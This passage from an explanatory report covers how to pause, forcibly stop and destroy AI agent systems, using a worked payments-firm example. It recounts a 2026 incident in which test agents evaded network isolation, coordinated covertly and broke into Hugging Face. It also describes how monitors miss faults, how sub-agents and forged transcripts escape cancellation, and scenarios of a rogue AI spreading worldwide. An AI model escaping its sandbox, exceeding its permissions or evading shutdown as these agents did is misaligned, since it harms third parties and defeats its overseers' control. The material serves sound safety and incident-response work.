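*H* should include only the harm that the command can still prevent, so it shrinks as the firm waits. It should cover everyone's losses, including those of people outside the firm, which the firm can easily leave out of its accounts. Some harms have no sensible price. If a fault could kill people, a threshold in dollars gives a false sense of precision, and it is better to pause on weak evidence.

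A needless stop can interrupt operations and lock records. Carlucci and colleagues add that it can also damage trust, making staff less likely to send or obey the next command. After eleven false alarms, this is a real danger for the example firm.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident shows how long it can take to stop AI agents completely after a first warning. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards switched off. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both limits and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

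| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | Security monitoring detected unusual network activity | Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
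| July 4–5 | Agents' activity brought down a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7–8 | The tests resumed, and agents regained internet access the next day | OpenAI did not stop the tests until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 19 | A new alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
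| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack | It told Hugging Face and blocked new runs of the test |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI reported the model family's workloads shut down by July 23 | It found one more version of the model and shut it down on July 29 |

The attack came two weeks after the June alert. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests for good came six days after the attack ended, and OpenAI's responders started work five and a half hours later. In those hours, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The last version of the model kept running for ten days after the first stop because OpenAI had not yet identified it. A complete list of running copies would have shortened that delay.

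The break-in ended without a command from OpenAI. Many of the agents' runs finished at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face then shut out the rest.

In STPA's terms, the stop was not sent on June 27, ended too soon on July 7 and came too late on July 19. On June 27, the on-call staff knew that the alert was real and which test had caused it, so the 8% problem of false alarms did not arise. They seem to have misjudged the possible harm. OpenAI would have lost some time and computing power by pausing one internal test, while the harm fell on another company.

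OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled the warnings.

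METR's investigation can't settle the question, because it focused on the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. The dates of OpenAI's alerts and stops therefore come from OpenAI's own account.

### Automatic triggers

OpenAI now plans to depend less on staff noticing a problem and deciding to act. It is expanding its use of AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page quickly. According to Axios, the eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

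Automatic triggers can respond faster than people. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went from running code in one place to controlling parts of several server clusters in under 13 hours. If both of OpenAI's half-hour periods ran to their limits, a pause would come an hour after detection, and the example firm's agents would have made 36,000 payments by then. Automation also avoids the delays that can occur when people fear for their careers or assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem.

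An automatic shutdown mechanism acts on every false alarm that a person would have double-checked. Anyone who can imitate the warning signs can trigger it. It may also interrupt a task at a point where stopping does damage.

A trigger is also useless against faults its monitor misses. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. These attacks were designed for the test, so the figures don't give a detection rate for ordinary use. If the example firm's monitor caught only 50% of faults, with the same 1% rate of false alarms, about 5% of alarms would indicate a real fault. That is still enough to justify a pause, but half of all faults would never set off the trigger.

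OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved that monitoring during the investigation to recognise this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence about how well the monitors would detect something new.

The decision rule is a reason to automate the commands that are easy to reverse and leave destruction to people. Carlucci and colleagues similarly propose automatically slowing agents that work faster than anyone can supervise them, or holding back their output until the monitoring catches up. The example firm could have its gateway cut the agents to 60 payments a minute as soon as an alarm sounds, then pause them if nobody responds within ten minutes. At most about 600 payments would go out before the pause, compared with 6,000 at full speed.

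### Thresholds for acting

An automatic trigger and a duty officer working at night both need a threshold set in advance. A year before the Hugging Face attack, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. They recommended that developers write definite escalation procedures and practise them in regular drills.

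A severity scale is one possible starting point for choosing a response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any sign of trouble, to 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrections don't work. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence of deliberate concealment.

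The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions because it began in a controlled test and harmed an outside company. The scale was designed to track how the risk develops across the field, and its levels don't specify which command to send. OpenAI's on-call staff could not have determined from it whether to stop the test on June 27.

OpenAI said in August that it was drawing up triggers based on specific events, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had already happened by the end of May. Responders can act on an event more easily than on a general level of concern, because they can establish whether the event has happened.

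The payments firm can use a number as its threshold. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a duplicate in normal operation, and the suspected fault raises that to one in 100. At full speed, the gateway would normally receive fewer than one duplicate in ten minutes, but about 60 with the fault. The firm could set the agents to pause automatically after ten duplicates in ten minutes, because the fault would produce that many in under two minutes and normal operation almost never would.

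## Forcing a running system to stop

After ten duplicates in ten minutes, the gateway pauses the example firm's agents, and payments should soon stop reaching the bank. If payments keep arriving, some agents did not receive the pause command or did not act on it, and the firm has to stop them by force.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, pending formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, if necessary by restricting the agents' network access and their communication with the servers that run the model. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes the NCSC as saying that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug". It also quotes Harshil Parikh of the security company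 Checkmarx, who compares an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends, and says "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting".

### The steps in order

| Step | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bar new work | New tasks, scheduled jobs, automatic restarts, new sub-agents | Agents that are already running |
| 2. Revoke credentials | Renewals, and requests to any service that checks with the issuer | Requests to a service that accepts a credential until it expires |
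| 3. Cut network access | Requests from the blocked machines | Copies on other machines; requests already sent |
| 4. End the processes | Every program the process manager can identify | Programs missing from its list |
| 5. Stop the model service | The next decision of any program that survived | Instructions a program has already received; programs with access to another model |
| 6. Settle work at outside services | Payments the bank can still cancel | Payments it has completed |
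| 7. Confirm quiescence | Nothing, but it shows whether the other steps worked | Routes that nobody knew about |

Blocking new work comes first because many systems replace programs that fail. Suppose the process manager works through a list of the 200 agents and stops ten per second, while a separate scheduler replaces each one three seconds later. After 23 seconds, the process manager has reported 200 successful stops, but 200 replacement agents are running.

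The ban has to cover sub-agents that the agents create themselves. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. A sub-agent that starts one second before the stop may therefore be able to do everything its parent could.

If the firm revokes credentials before it bars new work, each replacement agent can request a new credential. The firm also has to leave in place the credentials its own staff and tools need. The process manager uses one to log in to the hosts, and staff need one to read the bank's records and find out what happened to unanswered payments. If the agents share these credentials, revoking them locks out the people carrying out the stop.

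A network block cuts off agents whose credentials still work. It must stay in place until the procedure ends, because a blocked agent may save its requests and send them once the connection returns. The block also stops the bank's answers from reaching the agents, so the firm should treat the roughly 20 payments in progress as unanswered. If the firm wants a memory snapshot, it should take one now, before it ends the processes.

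Stopping the model service before ending the programs' processes would cause more disruption and achieve less. The programs can continue for a while without the model, but everyone else who uses it loses access at once, perhaps including the staff searching the logs. Once the processes have ended, stopping the service helps against any program the process manager missed. The operator should also cancel answers in progress, since a model server may keep working on a request after the program that sent it has ended.

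The firm can't properly settle its work at the bank until no more requests can leave, because the agents add ten payments a second to the list that staff are trying to check. But if the bank can recall a payment only within, say, ten minutes, staff should immediately ask it to recall known duplicates. Professional Security reports that the NCSC advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for third parties to tell whose agents they are dealing with. If every payment carries the firm's name and a task number, the bank can find all the payments from one task without waiting for a list.

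The firm can bar new work, revoke credentials and cut the network at the same time. If each step takes 20 seconds, at most 200 payments go out before all three are finished, compared with up to 600 in the minute it would take to do them one after another. The firm should end the processes only after the bar on new work takes effect. If the process manager lists the running agents before then, the list will miss any that start in the meantime.

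### Ending the right process

Even with a complete list, the process manager can end the wrong programs. Li and colleagues found that the identifier a coding agent gives to a task refers to a wrapper, a small program that starts the real one, so the real process can keep running after a stop is reported. Their experiments tested whether such controls work, not how often they fail in everyday use.

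On most operating systems, ending a program doesn't end the programs it started. To make sure they can all be stopped together, an operator can start each agent in its own container or, on Linux, its own control group, which keeps track of every process descended from the first one. A single command then ends them all. Afterwards, the operator should check the operating system's list of running processes, since the agent program may have a record only of the wrapper process and not of the processes it started.

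A similar mismatch occurs inside the agent program. In each of the six agent frameworks that Khan tested, at least one kind of tool could still act after the framework reported a cancellation. In five of them, all written in Python, the late action came from a tool running on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework couldn't interrupt. The cancel function made the framework stop waiting for the tool, but the tool kept running.

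Tools written so that Python could interrupt them did stop in the three frameworks where Khan tried this. In the sixth framework, which runs on JavaScript, even tools of that kind completed their action after the cancellation. Whether "cancel" works therefore depends on how each tool is written, which the person pressing the button usually doesn't know.

Time limits were also inconsistent. In three frameworks, the action still happened after the program had reported a timeout. A fourth, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the work finished. OpenAI's framework has the most sensible approach. It doesn't let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so they find out about the problem before anyone relies on the limit.

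Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records each step of a program so that the program can continue after a crash. A task that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and took no further action. Without those reports, the same task completed its action after the cancellation. This is expected behaviour, since Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative, but it means that adopting such an engine does not give a firm a reliable stop.

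Khan estimates that a late tool does damage only through the one action already under way. For the example firm, that means the 20 or so payments in progress, which staff have to check anyway. The damage is much worse if the real process survives behind a wrapper, because that process keeps making payments at full speed.

### How many payments still get out

Suppose the process manager ends 200 wrappers, but the 200 real agents are still running. If staff believe its report and don't revoke the agents' credentials, the agents will renew them every five minutes and keep making 600 payments a minute until somebody notices.

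If the credential service refuses renewals, the five-minute credentials limit the total to 3,000 payments (200 × 3 × 5), even though the processes are still running. At the suspected fault rate of one in a hundred, about 30 of those would be duplicates. If an attacker had taken over the agents, all 3,000 could be fraudulent.

The firm can reduce the number by issuing credentials that expire sooner or by having the bank's payment service block the agents. The expected numbers below assume that expiry times are evenly spread, and all the figures exclude payments already in progress.

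| Measure | Most payments that can still go out | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials last five minutes | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Credentials last one minute | 600 | 300 |
| Credentials last ten seconds | 100 | 50 |
| The bank blocks the agents' payments after five seconds | 50 | 50 |

Shorter-lived credentials increase the load on the credential service, from 40 renewals a minute with five-minute credentials to 1,200 with ten-second ones. They also make an outage of the service a bigger risk to the business, since with ten-second credentials an outage of more than ten seconds would stop all payments. A lifetime of one minute seems a reasonable compromise for this firm.

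A block at the payment service is better if the bank can apply it quickly, because it works regardless of how many processes are running, where they are or what credentials they hold. But if the bank takes two minutes to act, 1,200 payments go out first. The firm can block payments sooner at its own gateway, but that works only if the agents have no other route to the bank.

Khan built a gate of this kind, called SoundGate, which has to admit every action before the action takes effect. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured in the six frameworks. It added about a millisecond to each action and could admit about 12,000 a second, so a firm making ten payments a second would hardly notice it. Like the firm's gateway, it can't block an action that reaches the outside world by another path.

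The firm has to lift the block eventually, and payments the old agents left in a queue could then go through. To prevent this, the firm can attach a generation number to every payment, using 1 for the old agents and 2 for the restarted ones. Once the agents restart, the bank rejects every payment numbered 1.

The agents' saved sessions also need checking before a restart. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a message from the user. An agent that could write to its own transcript before the stop might leave instructions there for the restarted agent. It is safer to restart from a clean configuration and a list of unpaid invoices.

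### Proving that nothing can still act

To confirm that all activity has stopped, the firm could watch the bank's records for a while. It should count rejected requests as well as accepted ones, since an agent that is still running and trying to pay will produce about three rejections a minute. But a job scheduled for midnight makes no requests until then, so an hour without requests in the afternoon doesn't prove much.

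Zhu and Wang's proposed protocol replaces the wait with a complete account of everything that derives from a task's root, meaning its original grant of authority. At the example firm, the root might be the finance department's permission for the agents to pay invoices. Each credential, sub-agent, queued message, scheduled job or reserved payment has a record of the authority it depends on, so the firm can trace everything that derives from one root.

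Each root has a generation number, which Zhu and Wang call an epoch. The stop then works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires the current generation. From that moment, nobody can issue a new credential or create a sub-agent under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages in transit between them.
2. Each service on the list installs a fence, a rule that rejects every later request made under the retired generation.
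3. Each service returns a signed statement that accounts for everything it holds under that generation. A payment that the bank accepted before its fence went up needs a receipt showing that it came first.
4. A verifier matches every message in transit with exactly one outcome: accepted, rejected by a fence, or expired.

Without the last step, every service could report its state accurately and the combined result could still be wrong. For example, a queue could report that it is empty just after sending a payment, and the bank could report that nothing has arrived just before receiving it, so the combined reports would miss the payment in transit.

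Some work depends on more than one root, so ending everything connected to a retired root can stop work that should continue. Suppose an agent that checks suppliers' bank details serves both the payment run and the audit department, and permission from either is enough. When the firm stops the payment run, the agent can continue for the auditors once the system has recorded, in one indivisible step, that the agent now works under their authority alone. The agent must keep to what remains of the same task. If the work needed permission from both, it must stop when either permission is withdrawn.

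The verifier returns one of three results. "Quiescent" comes with a certificate. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still live, such as an open task or an unmatched message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier does not change either of the last two results to "quiescent" just because time has passed or an agent reports that it has stopped.

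The certificate proves that the listed services will accept no more requests under the retired authority, and that every request they accepted before their fences took effect has a receipt. It doesn't reverse payments or prove that every program is idle, so an agent could still be running somewhere.

That proof depends on nine assumptions, and two more are necessary to guarantee that a certificate will eventually arrive. The agent itself can be hostile. It may ignore a cancellation, create sub-agents just before the stop or reuse old credentials, and the proof still holds. The demanding assumptions concern everything around the agent:

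- The list includes every service and message route through which the authority could have an effect.
- Every listed service enforces its fence and keeps exact records.
- Nobody has compromised the signing keys, the services or the core of the host's operating system.

The agents in the July 2026 attack would have broken at least two of these, since they exchanged messages on an improvised board and took control of a machine beneath their own. An unlisted route is more dangerous, because the verifier has no reason to withhold the certificate.

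Zhu and Wang tested a version that ran locally, contacted no outside service and moved no money. In the central comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the stop began. It acknowledged the cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway. The action went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the one run where the ledger retired the generation but the service had no fence. The service rejected it in both runs with a fence. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a process tried to act on an out-of-date copy of the ledger.

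All 17 test cases gave the expected result, and a separately written checker confirmed them. The checker also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered and then made to look internally consistent. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected answers themselves, so the results show that the software follows the design, but not how real banks or queues would perform. The comparison is still good evidence for a fence at the payment service, because the fence was the only difference between the run that let the late action through and the two that stopped it.

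These measures need the bank's cooperation, which it may not want to give. Suppose the connection drops just after an agent sends a payment, and the bank offers no way to look up the payment, can't block it and sets no expiry time. The request may never have arrived, or it may be in a queue and go through tonight. The firm sees the same thing in both cases, so a verifier that uses only what the firm can see must answer "indeterminate". "Quiescent" would be false if the payment is in the queue, and "not quiescent" would be false if the request was lost. More computing power or a longer wait wouldn't resolve this.

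The firm can reduce this uncertainty before an emergency by having its bank agree to discard any payment request more than two minutes old. After two minutes, an unanswered request will have been either accepted or discarded. Zhu and Wang accept an expiry time as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy and the rule allows for differences between clocks. A way to look up payments by reference number would also help. If the bank offers neither, the firm should plan for some uncertainty after every stop and have somebody check the next day's statement.

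### From inside the host or from a separate device

A process manager usually runs on the same machine as the agents it has to stop. It can end one process and leave the others running, but an agent that takes over the machine can interfere with it. A separate device doesn't depend on that machine in this way.

NVIDIA (2026) describes such a system, called Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4. This processor handles a server's network traffic separately from the main processor, where the agents run. The BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, so Sentry can inspect and block traffic between an agent and the model without relying on the agent's own reports. It also examines the memory of the agent's environment for signs of an attack or misbehaviour.

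When Sentry detects a breach of the operator's rules, it can block an agent's access or cut its communications, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*. Sentry is supposed to keep working even after an agent has escaped its software sandbox or compromised the host, as happened at OpenAI in July.

NVIDIA, which makes Sentry, claims that it can contain an agent within milliseconds, but that speed is valuable only if Sentry detects the problem and acts without waiting for staff. If a command on the host takes two seconds, the example firm's agents make 20 more payments. A device that acts in ten milliseconds would prevent nearly all of those, but not the 18,000 payments that go out while staff spend half an hour deciding.

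Whether it can do that reliably is an open question, as Hardwareluxx points out. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* adds that the organisation using the agents has to write the rules. The example firm's rules would allow its agents to pay invoices, and would also allow a duplicate payment unless one of the rules checked for repeated invoice numbers.

A network device also leaves the process running. If it blocks only the path to the model, a program that has just received instructions from the model to make fifty payments can still send them. NVIDIA says that Sentry's gateway sits between an agent and its whole external environment, so it could block those payments too if the bank traffic passes through it. It cannot stop agents on a server without the device.

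The two methods work well together. The device can isolate the server first, and the process manager can then end the programs. If the agents have compromised the server, staff should keep it isolated and rebuild it.

### Commercial kill switches

Like MuleSoft, JetStream Security sells a stop control for agents. In a press release, *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents*, the company claims that its product halts a single compromised agent "in seconds" and leaves the others running. For the example firm, stopping one agent would delay three payments a minute, compared with 600 for a full stop.

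The difficulty is finding the faulty agent in time. If searching the logs takes 20 minutes, one faulty agent makes 60 more payments before anyone can use the switch. If the fault is in the model that all 200 agents share, there is no single faulty agent to find. A faster switch also would not have shortened the ten days OpenAI needed in July to find the last running version of its model.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after that summer's incidents that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough". A firm that buys one of these products should therefore decide in advance how long staff may search. The example firm could allow five minutes and then stop all 200 agents.

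## Destroying a system by remote command

After the example firm stops its 200 agents, the weights of the model behind them are still in storage, and anyone with the files and enough chips could run the model again. A destruction command is meant to prevent that. It can target the stored weights, the keys that decrypt them or the chips that run the model. The firm may also have to deal with copies that other people hold.

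Partial success is worth much less here than with other commands. A throttle that reaches 199 of the 200 agents prevents nearly all the harm, but if the firm erases seven of eight copies of the weights, the model can still run. If there are no other copies and each erasure has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of erasing them all is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

### Weights, keys, chips and outside copies

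| Method | What must be true beforehand | How to check it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | The receiver can reach every copy | Search the storage for the files | The contents, until new data replaces them; backups; weights in memory |
| Overwrite the files | The drive lets the command reach every storage cell | Read the drive back | Spare cells; backups; weights in memory |
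| Erase the decryption key | The firm encrypted every copy and knows where every copy of the key is | A signed record from the key hardware, and a failed attempt to decrypt | Unencrypted copies; weights in memory |
| Disable the chips | The maker built in a way to do it, and the chips have power | Someone on site tries to start them | The weights; everyone else's chips |
| Have other holders delete their copies | The firm knows who they are, and they are willing or legally bound | Their records, or an audit | Any copy they hide or don't know about |

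An ordinary delete takes a moment, even for one terabyte of weights, because it removes only the file's entry in the storage system's index. The weights stay on the drive, where recovery software can often read them until the system overwrites them.

Overwriting replaces the stored data with new data. At two gigabytes a second, this takes more than eight minutes for each one-terabyte copy. It is also unreliable on solid-state drives, which spread writes across many cells to even out wear, so the new data may go into different cells and leave the old data in place. Most drives have a built-in erase command that also covers the cells overwriting can miss, but the firm has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it correctly. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the US standards agency's guide to erasing storage, addresses how an organisation can establish that trust.

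The guide defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, so the right method depends on who might try to recover it. "Clear" methods prevent recovery with ordinary software, while "purge" methods are meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory. UTHSC, a medical university in Tennessee, counts a remote wipe of a mobile device only as "clear" and warns that nobody can verify the result. The same problem arises with a server in another city, because the only report of the erasure comes from the machine that was supposed to do it.

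Erasing the decryption key suits a remote command much better. Erasing a 32-byte key takes well under a second and makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups in other buildings. But any unencrypted file that an engineer saved during training survives, and anyone with a spare key can still decrypt the model. Firms keep spare keys because accidentally losing the only one would have the same effect as a destruction command. The firm therefore has to know where the spares are and be able to erase them too.

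The hardware that holds the key must also overwrite it, a step called zeroization, rather than just mark it as deleted. In 2025, NIST added guidance on zeroization and on when an organisation may rely on keys that an outside service manages. Some commercial key services disable a key at once but wait days before deleting it, which lets the firm cancel a deletion ordered by mistake.

None of these methods removes the weights from a model server that has already loaded them. The server keeps answering requests, and an intruder who controls it can save the weights to a new disk. The firm should therefore shut down the model servers before it erases the key. It should also check how much data has left the network. At 1.25 gigabytes a second, a full copy takes 800 seconds (just over 13 minutes) to send. But an intruder could first compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. A version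 a quarter of the size may work nearly as well and would take 200 seconds to send.

Chips are harder to destroy by command. Many contain electronic fuses, tiny links that a current can permanently alter, and a manufacturer could design a chip that refuses to start once a particular fuse has blown, but an owner can't add this later. A lock in the chip's software is easier to install, but if somebody can reinstall the software, the command is only a forced stop. A lack of response doesn't confirm that a chip has been destroyed, because it may have lost power. A firm that disabled 100 accelerators worth $30,000 each would lose $3 million of hardware and leave the weights untouched, so a thief with a copy could still run the model on rented chips.

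### Flight termination

Rocket ranges have used remote destruction for decades. A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket, missile or drone that has become dangerous. PSEMC's *Flight Termination System*, a manufacturer's guide, lists three main parts: a receiver, a safe-and-arm device and the part that ends the flight. The receiver gets the signal from the range's safety staff. The safe-and-arm device gets the signal to arm, unless already armed, and then the signal to fire. A charge cuts into the vehicle, and the force of the air breaks it apart.

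Separate commands make an accident less likely, because a single stray signal can't set off the charge. Kratos sells a portable system with separate codes to monitor, arm and destroy a missile. A second unit receives and decodes the transmissions, so staff can check what the transmitter sent.

The current US standard, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), sets requirements for a flight termination system's own receiver, batteries, wiring and explosives. Designers must analyse whether any single failure could disable the system. They must also do a "fratricide" analysis to check that destroying one part of the vehicle won't cut the connection to a charge elsewhere before that charge fires. The range's safety staff operate the control consoles, and the vehicle's owner may not activate the system without their approval.

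The commands have become harder to forge. Basic receivers respond to combinations of four tones, which anyone with a suitable transmitter could imitate. Orbital fitted its Antares rocket with a "high-alphabet" receiver, which holds a code unique to each vehicle. Honeywell's EFTR80-1, a newer receiver for missiles, launch vehicles and drones, decrypts its commands with the Triple DES cipher. The move to encryption is incomplete, though. The 2025 standard dropped the sections on high-alphabet receivers, but it still covers tone receivers as well as encrypted ones.

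Most of this applies to software. The example firm could use an arm command to shut down the model servers, save the evidence and open a ten-minute period in which the receiver will accept a destroy command. If no destroy command arrives, the receiver disarms itself. The receiver should run on separate key hardware with its own processor and power supply, because a program on the model server would fail along with the server. Encrypting the commands is easier than on a rocket, where equipment must be kept light. The fratricide analysis also has a software equivalent. If the firm cuts the network before the destroy command reaches the last storage site, the copy there survives.

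The reason for destroying the target applies less well to AI models. A rocket in flight has no safe stopped state. If its engines shut down, it falls, possibly with most of its fuel on board. Ranges can use gentler options where they exist, and the standard covers fuel shut-off valves and parachutes as well as explosives. A stopped model can stay in storage for years without harming anyone, provided nobody steals or restarts it. A rocket is also a single object that safety staff can watch break up on radar, whereas nobody can watch a model's last copy disappear in this way.

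### A kill signal for every device

In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) proposed a destruction command on a far larger scale. It is meant to destroy an artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much more capable than people, which they assume could have spread to every digital device. They argue that cutting the power would not be enough because the AI could restart from files on a disk, so they make its stored code and data the main target.

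Governments would require every new device to contain a hardware component that listens for the kill signal. The signal would first block the AI and any software it had written from all devices, while people kept using their devices. Deleting the AI's stored data would be a separate step, taken only if necessary. Each device would also have to keep the AI from coming back.

For the lock to work, a device must distinguish the AI's software from other software. Under the proposal, each device would run only programs it recognised as trusted and would confine approved AI-written software to a separate environment. Security functions would run on hardware separate from the main processor, and "key-safes" would hold the encryption keys where the AI could not reach them. If someone tampered with the switch, or nobody was left alive to use it, a dead man's switch would send the signal automatically.

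Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would let AI systems that obey the law keep backups in protected "shelters", so that destruction would not be total. The shelters would preserve what these systems had achieved and give hidden systems a reason to come forward. Public services would also have to work without the AI, because governments might otherwise hesitate to send the signal for fear of losing those services.

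The plan depends on securing billions of devices. A disconnected hard drive can't erase itself because it has no power. Some devices are forgotten in barns and fields, and people can print code on paper. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that older equipment is a problem, and would let governments destroy devices without the component in an emergency, but somebody would have to find those devices first. Even good encryption protects a command only between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it, so an AI that controlled the sender's screen or keyboard could change the order before it was encrypted.

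The people who decide whether to send the command are no easier to secure. A system that can persuade and deceive could convince them that the danger is invented, or stay hidden until the signal could no longer help. Most of the public would have to accept the destruction of their own equipment on the word of a few experts. A world organised enough to build all this might also be able to avoid releasing such an AI.

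That last objection is slightly overstated, because a single careless developer could release a dangerous system in an otherwise careful world. Putting receivers on only the largest data centres might also deny an AI most of the computing power it needed, though this much more modest scheme could not guarantee that every copy was gone.

### RAND's global options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do with existing or foreseeable tools if a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened human well-being on a catastrophic scale. The paper covers only options that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' agreement.

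**Nuclear pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts a metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless metal building reduces the field inside to a tenth, and nobody can predict the damage to real data centres without trying it. One detonation produces a field above 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, at that strength would take about 150 detonations, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for an attack and retaliate. The pulse would also destroy power grids and computers that people would need to fight what remained of the AI.

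**Internet shutdown.** This would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. Vermeer examines three methods:

- The companies that run the Internet's backbone could withdraw the routing information that tells other networks how to reach them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could shut them down. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
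- Crews could disconnect the physical exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Even a successful shutdown of the Internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it by other means and coordinate that work without the Internet. The shutdown would also block any kill command sent over the Internet.

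**Other AI programs.** "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for the AI and delete it. Both would need to break into computers and survive there. To defeat the rogue AI, a hunter might need so much independence that people could not control it, although it would have the advantage of being able to use whole data centres. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin their own kill switch, but notes that the rogue AI might find and use it.

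Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The AI programs look somewhat more promising than the other options but are highly speculative.

This analysis is preliminary and barely covers destroying one firm's model. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and suggests that they would probably be better wherever the targets are known. The analysis does undermine the idea that a government that missed the chance to stop a system locally could still stop it globally.

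### The case against destruction

Destroying a system that can be forced to stop adds little protection and removes options, such as examining it for evidence. Investigators may learn from logs that an agent paid an invoice twice, but they need the weights to run the model again in isolation, find the cause and check that a repair works. Evidence also matters in a political crisis. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attributing the attack correctly proved key to shaping the international response. A government that destroyed the system before investigating could lose its best means of showing where the attack came from.

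The firm also loses the service until it has trained or bought another model and tested it.

A working destruction command is also worth far more to an attacker than a stop command. With the costs used earlier to set thresholds for acting, a forged pause costs the example firm $50,000 and a forged destruction command costs $5 million. An attacker able to send a destruction command might extract a ransom just by threatening to send it. If the chance of a forged or mistaken destruction command is 1% a year, having the command costs the firm an expected $50,000 a year. The firm should install one only if it expects destruction to prevent more than $50,000 of harm a year beyond what a forced stop would prevent.

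Some developers have also promised to keep their models. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The US bill described earlier would require developers to preserve weights after an emergency order. A company under either obligation can't let an automatic trigger erase its last copy, and has to protect that copy from theft instead.

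### When destruction is still argued for

Destruction makes sense when the operator is about to lose the ability to keep the system stopped. Suppose an intruder is copying the example firm's encrypted weights and has almost reached the key. If the firm erases every copy of the key first, the stolen files are useless. This is the rare case in which a remote command can destroy a copy that someone else holds. Erasing the key fails if the intruder already has a copy of it or has taken decrypted weights from a server's memory.

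A second argument is that stopping a system may not end the threat. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containing a runaway AI from neutralising the threat. The system may survive containment, but responders have to neutralise the threat before they lift the containment, or the original danger returns. After an accident, it may be enough to disable whatever let the agents coordinate. But an AI working against its operators might have left dormant copies on other machines, ready to restart when the containment ends.

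This is a good argument for erasing every unauthorised copy, but it doesn't follow that the firm must erase its own last copy. The firm could keep that copy encrypted and offline, and require several people to approve access.

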